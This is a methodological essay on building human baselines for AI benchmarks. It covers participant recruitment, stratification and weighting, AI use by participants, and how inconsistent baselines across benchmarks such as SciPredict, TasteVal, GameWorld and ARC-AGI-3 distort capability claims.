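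Simulated teamwork explains little of the difference between MAI-DxO and the physicians, though it may also make the comparison seem unfair. MAI-DxO makes one language model play five doctors who debate the case, and its most accurate version runs several of these panels, while each physician worked alone. But OpenAI's o3, the model behind that version, scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and no panel.

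The instructions may also have lowered the physicians' scores. The physicians had no time limit, but Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. A doctor with a puzzling patient in hospital would usually have much longer to think.

Giving every case to the right specialist would reveal part of the diagnosis, because a rheumatologist who receives a case can infer that somebody thinks it is rheumatic. Evaluators could avoid this by starting each case with a generalist who decides which specialist to call, as happens in practice.

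### Questions matched to the subfield

Finding the right specialist is easier for a question about a laboratory method, because its topic is obvious and reveals nothing about the answer. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, takes advantage of this. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes the original version, which had 322 questions, most with an image. Each presents an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The virologists who wrote the questions averaged just under six years of research experience. Other experts checked their work, and SecureBio dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web.

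Virologists in the baseline listed the areas they knew best and answered questions from those areas. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that they had internet access, and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that they had not written or reviewed any of the questions they answered. These conditions were far more generous than the physicians', but the virologists averaged only 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%.

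Those two percentages cover different questions, since o3 took the whole test and each virologist saw only part of it. SecureBio therefore also compared o3 with each virologist on that person's own questions, and o3 did better than 94% of the virologists. AI Frontiers reports that the older GPT-4o beat 53% in the same kind of comparison. Matching the questions matters because a virologist who works on influenza vaccines might do badly on a question about growing a different virus, and that would be poor evidence of what a specialist in that virus knows.

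The virologists chose their own areas of expertise, and self-reported expertise can be unreliable, as it was for the crowdworkers who claimed to be experts in English. Working virologists probably have a better idea of which methods they know. Their poor performance in those areas is harder to explain. SecureBio notes that each answer reflects the consensus of a few virologists and suggests that individuals are worse at identifying that consensus than models trained on the whole field's writings.

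Some of the official answers may also be wrong. SecureBio found a few questions on which AI systems consistently disagreed with the experts' answer, and a virologist who disagreed for good reason would have been marked wrong. Virologists may also rarely solve such problems alone. The virologist who wrote the SecureBio post recalls showing pictures of failed experiments to several colleagues during a doctorate. The 22.1% is a baseline for one specialist with a web browser, and a laboratory group might score much higher.

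*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model's results on the test only for questions without images, which make up 107 of the 279 now in the benchmark. Those results can't be compared directly with the virologists' 22.1%, because the virologists' questions came from the full set. The report also covers a companion test on dangerous human pathogens, with questions again tailored to each expert. On that test, 31% is enough to beat the median specialist, though it would look like a failure to anyone who hadn't seen the baseline.

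The typical specialist may be too high a standard for biosecurity. AI Frontiers argues that AI companies have begun to set their thresholds for concern so high that real virologists, who are skilled enough to cause serious harm, would fall below them. An official who wants to know when a model becomes dangerous should compare it with the least skilled person who could cause such harm. A patient choosing between a model and a consultant would want a much higher standard, though.

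### A second attempt with background knowledge

Sehwag and colleagues also assigned questions by subfield in *SciPredict*, which tests whether people and models can forecast the results of new experiments. They divided the questions among 33 subfields and say that each expert worked within an area of active research. However, the backgrounds they list include zoology for questions on quantum physics and particle physics, and software engineering for questions on microbiology. The percentages they report fit a group of 39 people that included seven physicists, probably too few to provide specialists in all nine branches of physics. The human baseline therefore appears to mix specialists with scientists from more distant fields, in unknown proportions.

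After the experts had answered, Sehwag and colleagues showed them the background facts that the models also received, and asked the same questions again.

| Test-taker | Correct without background facts | Correct with background facts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.27% | 27.33% | 2.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.05% | 27.33% | 4.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.58% | 22.80% | 2.22 |
| Human experts | 20.25% | 20.99% | 0.74 |
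| OpenAI o3-mini | 19.84% | 21.40% | 1.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.04% | 22.88% | 5.84 |

The experts' gain amounts to three more correct answers out of 405, one each in physics, chemistry and biology. Six of the 15 models beat the experts in the first round and ten did in the second, so the background facts changed which models could be said to exceed experts.

One explanation is that the experts already knew the facts, as they should if they were well matched to the questions. Another is that they had little reason to reconsider. In an example Sehwag and colleagues published, a participant gives the same number in both rounds and repeats the reasoning almost word for word. It would have been a better test to give a second group of experts the facts from the start, because they would have had no earlier answer to defend.

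The same participant cites specific figures from earlier papers, which suggests that at least some experts looked things up. Sehwag and colleagues gave the models no web access, to keep them from finding the published results. If the experts could search, they had an advantage that is not mentioned in the headline comparison.

The overall average also hides large differences between fields. Without the background facts, Gemini 3 Pro matched the experts in physics, where both scored 26%, but scored much higher than they did in chemistry, 26% to 9%. Either the chemistry questions were unusually hard for people or they were a poorer match for the chemists' expertise.

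The experts could also tell which results they were likely to predict correctly, an ability that average accuracy does not measure. Sehwag and colleagues asked both experts and models to rate how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts got about 5% right when they thought prediction impossible and about 80% right when they thought it very feasible. The models stayed at around 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory that acted only on predictions rated feasible would do much better with the experts, even though several models had higher average scores.

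### Reading before the test

For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) paid their experts to study before the test began. The benchmark measures part of what AI researchers call research taste, specifically skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing the text for training a small language model. The test-taker describes experiments in words, and a separate AI model, the same one for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip.

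Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. During this time they had only a broad summary of the problem they would face. At least two people attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt became the baseline.

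The main measure is a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the human baseline needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach it

If the best researcher reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the times at the lower of the two final scores.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That means it needed about 17 hours to match what the baseline achieved in 40, though anything from 9 to 35 hours would fit the data. GPT-6 Astra had a multiplier of 1.6, but its interval included 1, so it may have been no faster than the best researchers. Opus 5.5 had a smaller lead in the quality of its final results, where its improvement over a deliberately weak solution was 1.14 times as large as the baseline's.

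The 2.3 figure is an indirect estimate. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and then converted the results into human terms using models that they could measure against both Opus 5.0 and the human baseline. The confidence interval allows for variation between tasks and between a model's attempts, but it treats the human baseline as fixed, so it does not include the chance that a different group of researchers would have set a higher or lower standard.

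Jaffe and Sherburn describe the reading as a way to strengthen the human baseline. This is more accurate than calling it a way to equalise preparation with the models, which had been trained on much of the research literature. In sixteen hours, a person can catch up on recent papers in a familiar area, but cannot read anywhere near as much text as a model is trained on.

People also could not learn how the test works from the reading. An automatic monitor rejected any proposed experiment that was too vague for the coding model to carry out. The best human attempts averaged 5.6 rejections, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all the human attempts, the share of proposals rejected was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing than in the first ten, so the researchers were evidently learning how to write instructions for an AI coder as they went. This may not have hurt them much, because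 rejected proposals used no computing time, but a practice task would have removed that doubt.

A stronger baseline is still useful. Researchers normally read about a new project before starting it, so a test that allows no reading would understate how well they perform on the job. The reading also makes it harder to dismiss the model's win on the grounds that the humans' knowledge was out of date. To test whether preparation affects the result, Jaffe and Sherburn could randomly assign researchers to no reading, 4 hours or 16 hours. If those with 16 hours did no better than those with 4, more reading would probably not help. If scores kept rising, the 2.3 figure would partly reflect how long the researchers read.

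### The best expert in the sample

Using the best human attempt on each task raises the baseline further. If researchers' results follow a bell curve, the better of two averages 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of three 0.85. The 24 researchers made one attempt each, an average of three per task, so the baseline is well above the typical participant and is probably higher on tasks that more people tried. The model's figure, by contrast, is an average over six attempts per task. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical researcher in the study would therefore be larger than 2.3.

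Using the best score instead of the average would also change the other results substantially. The best accounting score was about 90%, against an average of 37%, and the best physician got 41% of cases right, against an average of 20%. Evaluators who want to know whether a model can replace ordinary professional work should use the average score of the people who do that work. The best score is more relevant to a claim that a model is superhuman, provided the sample includes people near the top of the field. There is no evidence that the 12 accountants or 21 generalists included such people.

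A top score also partly reflects luck. Each of the 21 physicians attempted about 36 cases. If all of them had been equally good, with a 20% chance of getting any case right, the luckiest would still have scored about 33%. Some of the best physician's lead is therefore probably luck. Evaluators can correct for this by giving the highest scorers new cases and using only their scores on those cases as the baseline.

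## How to recruit and stratify participants

Evaluators could avoid many of the problems in the accounting, medical and virology baselines by deciding what they want to claim before they recruit anyone. Suppose a company has built a model that works out why DNA cloning experiments fail. (Cloning here means putting a piece of DNA into bacteria, which then copy it.) The company might want to claim that the model beats the average person who does this work, that it matches specialists, or that a beginner who uses it can manage without a supervisor. The first two claims need different groups of participants, and the third needs a different kind of study, in which some beginners get the model and others don't.

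### From the claim to the participants

A usable claim specifies the task, the comparison group and the conditions. Instead of "expert-level at biology", which specifies none of these, a company could say that its model diagnoses failed cloning experiments more accurately than the average person who does cloning in a university laboratory, when that person works alone for an hour with web access. If the company writes this down before the study, it can't later pick whichever group the model happened to beat.

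The claim determines the reference population, which here includes both new technicians and senior scientists. The company also needs to know roughly what share of this population are beginners so it can calculate an average. Staff lists from a few dozen departments might be enough to estimate this share.

Next, the company decides which kinds of experience to fix, which to vary and which only to measure. It would vary domain expertise, because the population varies in it. It could rule out familiarity with the context by using experiments from laboratories where none of the participants have worked, and even out task familiarity by giving everyone the same practice. It may be enough to measure familiarity with the software by asking participants how often they use it. The company should exclude anyone who has already seen the test questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of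 short tasks meant to be easy for people, excluded everyone who had written or reviewed a task.

Score differences between groups are hard to interpret when the groups differ in several ways. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, took its human baseline from 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. Choosing the groups in advance was sensible, but they differ in age, education and type of work, so if the engineers scored higher than the students, nobody could tell which of these differences was responsible.

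Credentials are a reasonable first screen, but people with the same credentials can differ greatly in skill. The entry requirements for biologists in *ABC-Bench*, for example, could admit both a recent doctoral graduate and the head of a laboratory. A short skill test separates such people better. METR says in its advertisement for baseliners, *Contractor Software Engineers*, that it judges applicants on a sample task and doesn't require formal credentials.

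Rejecting applicants based on a skill test also changes whom the baseline represents. Suppose the company accepts only the top half of applicants on a test that correlates at 0.5 with the benchmark. If scores follow a bell curve, this raises the baseline by about 0.4 standard deviations. The company should therefore use the test mainly to assign people to groups, and reject applicants for low scores only if its claim is about people above the cut-off.

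Recruiting through websites can select for experience by accident. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025), a study of writing with AI help, accepted only people with at least 1,000 previous submissions on the platform. This is a natural way to look for reliable workers, but it also selects people who have had a lot of practice at following test instructions.

The company then defines its strata, sets a quota for each and writes a rule for borderline cases, all before it sees any scores. It might count people with less than a year of cloning experience as novices, those who clone regularly as practitioners, and those who develop or teach the methods as specialists. If it set these definitions after seeing the scores, it could move a strong practitioner into the specialist group and change both groups' averages.

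Participants should mostly get questions from subfields they know, as *SciPredict* intended for its scientists. All participants should also answer some shared questions, because otherwise a low score from the specialists could mean either that they were weak or that their questions were hard.

### Briefing, time and pay

Everyone should get the same written briefing. The one for *AwarenessBench* covered the test's length, when to take breaks and which aids participants could use, such as calculators and dictionaries. Burnell and colleagues want people to see any worked examples that are in the model's prompt. A few practice questions with feedback would also keep people from losing marks by misunderstanding the answer format. For work that people normally prepare for, the company could pay them to read beforehand, as Jaffe and Sherburn did.

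A small pilot helps to set the time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes sample text about an imaginary study that chose an eight-hour limit after trying the test on three experts, whom it then excluded from the baseline. *ABC-Bench* might have benefited from such a pilot, because some of its biologists probably ran out of time. They spent 175 hours on 34 scored attempts and apparently two incomplete ones, an average of almost five hours per attempt, and the limit was five hours.

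Pay affects both who applies and how hard they work. The same biologists earned a flat fee that worked out to about $40 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. METR's advertisement offers engineers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. In the imaginary study, experts earn $200 an hour plus a bonus that rises with their score, which is probably closer to what it takes to get a specialist's full effort.

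### Weighting the strata

Suppose the company ends up with the following participants:

| Stratum | Share of the population | Average score | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50% | 30 | 2 |
| Practitioners | 40% | 55 | 8 |
| Specialists | 10% | 80 | 10 |

Half of the 20 participants are specialists, who make up only a tenth of the population. The participants' average score is 65, while the population average is 0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 55 + 0.1 × 80 = 45. A model that scores 58 is therefore 13 points above the population average but 7 points below the sample average.

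The company can correct this without testing anyone else, by weighting each stratum's average by its share of the population:

weighted mean = W₁m₁ + W₂m₂ + W₃m₃

variance of the weighted mean = W₁²s₁²/n₁ + W₂²s₂²/n₂ + W₃²s₃²/n₃

For each stratum, W is its share of the population, m its average score, s the standard deviation of its scores, and n its number of participants.

Weighting removes the bias but doesn't make up for having only two novices. If the standard deviation is 12 points in every stratum, the weighted mean has a standard error (the square root of its variance) of 4.6 points, and the two novices account for 86% of the variance. Recruiting the same 20 people as 10 novices, 8 practitioners and 2 specialists would reduce the standard error to 2.7 points. Even with only two novices, the 95% confidence interval is about 36 to 54, so the model still scores above the population average.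 In practice the interval should be wider, because two people are too few to estimate how much novices' scores vary.

The shares may be wrong too, so the company should check how much an error would matter. If practitioners stay at 40%, specialists would have to make up 36% of the population, instead of 10%, for its average to reach 58, so no plausible error in the staff lists would change the company's conclusion. However, weighting doesn't correct for who volunteers within a stratum, and two novices who chose to spend an hour on cloning problems may be unusually keen.

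The best quotas depend on the claim. To estimate the population average, recruiting in proportion to each stratum's share of the population works well when scores vary about equally within each stratum. For a claim about specialists, the company should spend its money on recruiting specialists. A claim about practitioners would be the most expensive to support here, because the model leads them by only three points. The company would need about 62 practitioners to get a 95% interval of plus or minus three points.

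Evaluators should publish the average, the spread and the number of participants for each stratum, whatever claim they are making. Readers interested in a different population can then weight the strata to match it.

### Separating people from tasks

The calculation above treats a score as a fact about a person, but it also depends on which tasks the person got. A mixed-effects model estimates both influences together. For tasks that people either pass or fail, a simple version is:

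log-odds of success = experience effect + person effect − task difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance. The experience effect is the same for everyone in a stratum, and the person effect is how much better or worse someone is than the stratum's average. Suppose an average novice has log-odds of 0 on an average task and an average specialist has 1.5, which is an 82% chance. On a task with a difficulty of 1, the specialist's chance falls to 62% and the novice's to 27%. A specialist with a person effect of 0.5 would have a 73% chance on that harder task.

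The model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate value for each level of experience but treats participants and tasks as random draws from larger groups. For those groups, it estimates how much the members vary. This lets evaluators draw conclusions about people and tasks outside the study.

The terms can be separated only if different people attempt some of the same tasks. The model attributes a result to the person if she passes tasks that most others in her stratum fail, and to the task if people in every stratum fail it. If specialists see only specialist questions and novices see only easy ones, it's impossible to tell whether experience or difficulty caused the difference in their results.

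Xu and colleagues used a model of this kind to compare people working alone with combinations of people and AI. The model had separate terms for the participant, the question and the question's dataset. They used simulated studies to decide how many questions they needed. In these, 250 questions were enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between people (80.6%) and AI (87.7%). Detecting the smaller gap between AI and a human-AI combination (89.3%) took 1,500 questions.

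The statistical model also needs a term for groups of related tasks. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), METR's roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. Someone who is good at one task in a family will probably be good at the others, so an analysis that treated all 230 as independent would understate the uncertainty in its results.

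With few participants per task, estimates of each task's difficulty are very uncertain. If 60% of the population can do a task and three people try it, there is a 22% chance that all three succeed and a 6% chance that all three fail. A mixed-effects model deals with this by pulling extreme results towards the average, so a task that all three passed gets an estimate well below 100%. This is sensible for the benchmark as a whole but can hide a task that is easy. With one or two people from each stratum per task, the model also can't be used to separate specialists' task-specific advantage from chance.

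Adding tasks doesn't make up for having few participants. If eight practitioners all trained in the same laboratory, asking each of them 500 questions will estimate more precisely how people from that laboratory perform, but it won't show how practitioners trained elsewhere would do.

Using the same few answers both to choose the tasks and to report the baseline makes the baseline even less reliable, as it did for GPQA Diamond. For *Humanity's First Exam*, four people tried each of 315 tasks and got 80.3% of the answers right. The final benchmark has 136 tasks, each solved by at least three of the four, and the same people's accuracy on those is 90.8%. Some of the increase is genuine, because the benchmark is meant to contain easy tasks. But a task that each person has only a 70% chance of solving would pass this filter 65% of the time, so four new people would probably score below 90.8%.

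### Representative adults or documented experts

In a 2026 proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues suggest testing a representative sample of adults with upper secondary education, then calculating what percentage of the sample an AI system outperforms on each of ten broad abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median on all ten would beat at least half of the sample on each, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. They acknowledge, however, that no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

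Percentiles depend on the mix of participants, just as averages do. In the cloning example, if scores within each stratum follow a bell curve, a model that scores 58 outperforms about 74% of the population but only about 36% of a sample with the same mix as the company's. Estimating high percentiles also requires many participants. A random sample of 100 adults has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%.

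*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist, mainly of what to disclose, for AI developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. For a human baseline, a report must at least give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, their time limit and the resources they could use. For full credit, it must also cover how the evaluators recruited and motivated participants, how long participants spent, how uncertain the scores are, and any important differences from the AI's test. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another reference point, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of experts.

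The standard rates reports rather than studies, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a poor sample. Disclosure is still valuable, because readers can't compare human and model scores fairly without knowing how their tests differed. For example, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for six ChemBio benchmarks. When Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) added published expert scores in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, the model was ahead on three and plausibly level on the other three. But the experts' virology score came from a harder version of the test, in which they had to identify every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one.

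The DeepMind proposal suits claims about general intelligence, such as the claim that an AI system has the full range of abilities of ordinary educated adults. It would be of little use for deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If one adult in 10,000 has the relevant training, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one such person. For that claim, officials need a baseline from people with the relevant skills, reported in enough detail to judge how skilled they were, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks.

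Evaluators could follow both proposals by testing a representative sample and reporting it according to the STREAM standard. Neither proposal is enough for the cloning company, though. Hardly anyone in a representative sample would ever have cloned DNA, and the reporting standard would require the company to describe its biologists but wouldn't require it to include technicians.

### Rare experts and long tasks

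Some specialists are so rare that evaluators have to ask each participant to suggest others. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether AI systems that play a character stay consistent, recruited its baseline of 63 people this way, in five waves over two weeks, and stopped once the results had stabilized. The referrals skewed the sample towards Koreans. Stable results suggest that more people from the same network would score about the same, but they are weak evidence about people outside it.

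Starting several referral chains from people who don't know one another would help, for example with researchers in different countries who have recently published papers. Evaluators could also limit how many people each participant may refer. This may not work in a very small field, because everyone qualified may know one another and some may have written the test.

Long tasks are expensive even when experts are easy to find. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, the 3,200 hours of work needed for two baselines on each of 50 very long tasks could easily cost over a million dollars. At METR's advertised rates, this work would cost $320,000 without bonuses and $800,000 with the maximum bonus, not counting failed attempts.

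The best way to save money is probably to time people on a random subset of the tasks and have experts estimate how long the rest would take. The experts should also estimate the timed tasks, without seeing the results. If those estimates are 30% too long on average, the evaluators can scale down the others by the same factor. A correction based on ten tasks is rough, though, and it would be misleading if the evaluators timed only the shortest or easiest ones.

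*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that AI judges could estimate how long tasks take people, which would be much cheaper than timing them. Somebody would still have to check the estimates against human times, and a judge that is accurate on 8-hour tasks might not be accurate on 80-hour ones. The essay also says that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more are not fully self-contained. On those tasks, a contractor with no knowledge of the project would be a poor comparison, however much the evaluators paid.

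### Participants who use AI

Whether participants may use AI should depend on the claim. For a claim about human ability, evaluators should ban AI use. If an employer wants to know whether a model could replace staff who use AI every day, the staff should have their usual tools. Evaluators should avoid partial restrictions. Xu and colleagues allowed participants to use AI tools but told them not to rely exclusively on those tools. The participants' 38% score on GPQA Diamond is hard to interpret because some of the answers may have come partly from a chatbot.

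Undetected AI use can distort a baseline. If one participant in ten copies the answers of a model that scores 90%, and the rest score 40% by themselves, the baseline rises from 40% to 45%. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found signs of AI use in under 10% of survey responses on the recruitment platform Prolific but over 80% on its competitor Mechanical Turk.

The most direct evidence of how often online participants use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched 712,930 submissions by 408 Prolific workers with the workers' ChatGPT histories. All of the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. They used it for only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers used it for at least one. Five percent of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions.

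The rate in human baselines is probably higher than 1%. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and baselines are often both. Sehgal and colleagues also left out anything that took more than two hours, and they could not see the workers' use of other chatbots.

Common safeguards have obvious gaps:

| Safeguard | Limit |
|---|---|
| Accept only workers with high approval rates | Researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' data, and 99.7% of the others |
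| Look for an AI-like writing style | Useless for multiple-choice answers |
| Block pasting and warn people who leave the page | People can use a second device |
| Ask for a screen recording | Few people may volunteer one |

The second safeguard is popular anyway. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had collected written answers online had noticed AI-generated ones, most often because of their style. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) combined warnings and paste-blocking with a check on whether people paused and revised as they typed, but acknowledges that a careful participant could still cheat undetected by using another device. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* offered participants $5 for an optional screen recording, and only 11 of 60 sent one.

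Evaluators who ban AI should therefore make screen recording a condition of payment, or test people in person. A recording doesn't show the participant's phone, so in-person testing is more reliable, but it excludes experts who live far away. For large online studies, Sehgal and colleagues recommend checking workers' records across many studies. Removing the worst 5% would have cut assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%, if someone could have identified those workers in advance.

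A ban on AI use also affects who takes part. In METR's (2026) experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers, participants had to do some of their work without AI. More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to work without it. Those who still agree may rely on AI less, so their results may not represent the profession.

*Cyborg evals*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most software engineers now depend on AI so much that they would be slower without it than engineers were a few years ago. It gives the hypothetical example of a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 hours without AI today. If the essay is right, a new baseline from engineers working without AI would make tasks look longer and models look more capable. Recruiting engineers who have never used AI would not help much, because they are rare and unrepresentative.

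The essay proposes comparing people who have the current generation of AI with people who have the next. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build other AI agents, uses a simpler version. Two people attempted each task with a coding assistant running on Claude Opus 4.8, and their results were compared with those of an agent running on the same model. The agent did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, even though its result was averaged over successful attempts only. This suggests that a skilled person still added something to the model.

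A baseline from engineers who use an AI assistant is useful to employers, but it rises whenever the assistant improves. A model could therefore improve a great deal and still lose to assisted engineers two years in a row. Evaluators who want to track progress should keep the old unaided results and reuse the original tasks until models can do them all.

### Motivation and practice

Attention checks catch people who click at random. In the online part of *HumanVQA*, 84 of the 100 participants passed all eight checks, and Kang and colleagues accepted people who failed at most two. But someone can pass these checks and still put little thought into a hard question. *AwarenessBench* paid participants $70 for a test of up to five hours if their answers passed the quality screens, so they had no financial reason to do more than pass.

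Paying for correct answers is the best remedy, but it has side effects. METR's payments encouraged some baseliners to abandon hard tasks for easier ones, and larger rewards make asking a chatbot more tempting. Bonuses therefore work best alongside supervision and a base payment that covers the full time allowed. Cutting pay also causes problems. METR believed that reducing its rate from $150 to $50 an hour changed which developers took part.

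Practice effects are easier to manage. Kang and colleagues prepared 96 versions of their session so that every question appeared under each of the four viewing conditions. This design, called counterbalancing, keeps practice from favouring one condition over another. Practice still affects the average, though, because participants gain experience with the task as they work through the 240 questions.

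Evaluators can measure how much participants improve with practice by randomising the order of the questions and adding each question's position to the mixed-effects model. If the claim is about first-time users, evaluators can count only the earliest answers, much as ARC Prize counts only first attempts. Fatigue complicates the measurement because it may make participants worse while practice makes them better, and the two effects can cancel out. Shorter sessions with more participants would reduce both effects, if evaluators can find enough people.

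## How inconsistent baselines change capability claims

Good recruitment gives one benchmark a sound baseline, but people generally judge an AI system by several benchmarks together, and the human scores usually come from different kinds of groups. *VISTA*, an October 2026 paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a useful example because its appendix describes these groups clearly. The paper presents a harness, also called VISTA, that saves every image a model receives and lets the model return to any of them and zoom in. The paper reports results on four benchmarks next to human scores taken from the benchmarks' designers.

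ARC-AGI-3 is one of the four. GameWorld has 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including versions of Tetris, Pac-Man and Minesweeper. AI GameStore adapts 100 popular phone and computer games into short tests, ten of which are public. BabyVision uses 388 questions about pictures to test visual skills that children develop early, such as following one line through a tangle.

| Benchmark | Human group | Relevant experience | Number of people | Statistic | GPT-5.6 Sol with VISTA, against people |
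|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (25 public games) | Members of the public | First attempt at each game | 486, about ten per game | Median of those who finished each level | 9,126 actions against 17,135 |
| GameWorld | Computer science postgraduates | One new to the games, one who had practised | 2, but only the novice serves as the reference | The novice's own success rate | 63.3% against 55.3% |
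| AI GameStore (10 public games) | Online participants | One two-minute session per game | 106, about 11 per game | Median for each game | 120 to 149 against 100 |
| BabyVision (39 questions) | Adults with at least a bachelor's degree | University education | 16 | Average accuracy | 63.2% against 92.3% |

By these figures, the model beats people on three benchmarks and loses on the fourth. Its GameWorld result depends on which student it is compared with. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also tested a student who had studied the rules and practised the controls. This student succeeded at 77.1% of the tasks, or about 131, compared with 108 for the model and 94 for the novice. On a second measure, which gives credit for partial progress, the model scored 79.3%, much closer to the practised student's 82.6% than to the novice's 64.1%.

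Even "novice" is a debatable label. Ouyang and colleagues report that this student had no earlier exposure to the games, but a computer science postgraduate who has never played Tetris, Pac-Man or Minesweeper would be unusual. They may have meant no exposure to the benchmark's own versions. The benchmark also averages five tasks per game, so the student had some practice at most games by the end.

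The same problem affects AI GameStore, whose participants *VISTA* calls "fresh human players". Its games were adapted from titles on bestseller charts, and people who compared them with the originals rated their mechanics 85.6 out of 100 for similarity, against 16.8 for unrelated games. Anyone who had spent months playing an original would have had a large advantage. The models may have had an advantage too. *VISTA* acknowledges that the models were released after the public benchmarks, so their training data could have included the games.

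When GameWorld appeared in April 2026, the best agent succeeded at 21.2% of tasks, well below both students, so the choice of baseline mattered little. It began to matter when the model's score rose above one student's but stayed below the other's.

### Which person's score counts

Evaluators can get very different baselines from the same participants, depending on whose score they use. Suppose groups of ten people take a test on which scores roughly follow a bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. On average, the best person in a group scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 73, and the second-best scores 1.00 standard deviation above it, or 65.

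| Human reference | Expected score | Result for a model that scores 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Average or median of ten people | 50 | 12 points ahead |
| Median of the top five, if only they finish | 60 | 2 points ahead |
| Second-best of ten | 65 | 3 points behind |
| Best of ten | 73 | 11 points behind |
| Best of 100 | 88 | 26 points behind |

The model outperforms about 79% of people in every row. ARC-AGI-3 switched its human baseline from the second-best player to the median finisher, so results from before and after the change can't be compared until they are rescored. As the last row shows, the best score, unlike the average, rises as evaluators test more people.

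Using a single participant, as in GameWorld, doesn't systematically favor the human or the model, but the result depends heavily on luck. In the example above, one randomly chosen person would score between 21 and 79 about 95% of the time. Suppose novices' success rates on GameWorld have a standard deviation of 10 points. If we otherwise know only that one novice scored 55.3%, the next has about a 29% chance of beating the model's 63.3%.

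### Averages across benchmarks

If some human baselines come from novices and others from experts, a model's average score relative to those baselines doesn't show how it compares with either group. Suppose a model scores 1.2 times a novice baseline on one benchmark and 0.8 times an expert baseline on another. The average is 1.0, which looks like human level. But if experts score 1.5 times as much as novices on both benchmarks, the model scores 1.2 times the novice level and 0.8 times the expert level on each, so it is better than novices and worse than experts.

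GameWorld's results are close to this example. The model's success rate is 1.14 times the novice's and 0.82 times the practised student's, and the two ratios average 0.98.

The mix of baselines can also change the average even when the model stays the same. The model in the example would average 1.1 with three novice baselines and one expert baseline, but 0.9 with one novice baseline and three expert baselines.

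When scores are averaged across games, the choice of human baseline can change which of two models looks better. Suppose novices score 10 on one game and 100 on another, while experts score 40 and 120. Model X scores 20 and 100, and model Y scores 10 and 180. If we divide each model's score by the human score on the same game and average the results, X leads by 1.5 to 1.4 with the novice baseline, but Y leads by 0.88 to 0.67 with the expert baseline.

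| Model and baseline | First game | Second game | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, relative to novices | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.41 |
| Y, relative to novices | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| X, relative to experts | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Y, relative to experts | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

X is ahead by the arithmetic mean when novices are the baseline, but Y is ahead when experts are. X is ahead by the geometric mean with either baseline, because changing the baseline divides every model's geometric mean by the same number. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong et al., 2026) uses the geometric mean to combine its games, but counts any score below 1% of the human median as 1%. The models it tested scored that low on 30 to 40% of the games, so the choice of baseline could still affect the ranking. The geometric mean also doesn't make "human level" more meaningful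 when the people who set it differ from game to game.

### From a games tester to world records

Researchers had a similar dispute over Atari video games. In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned 49 of these games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Its designers compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* gives the formula:

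human-normalised score = 100 × (agent's score − random score) ÷ (tester's score − random score)

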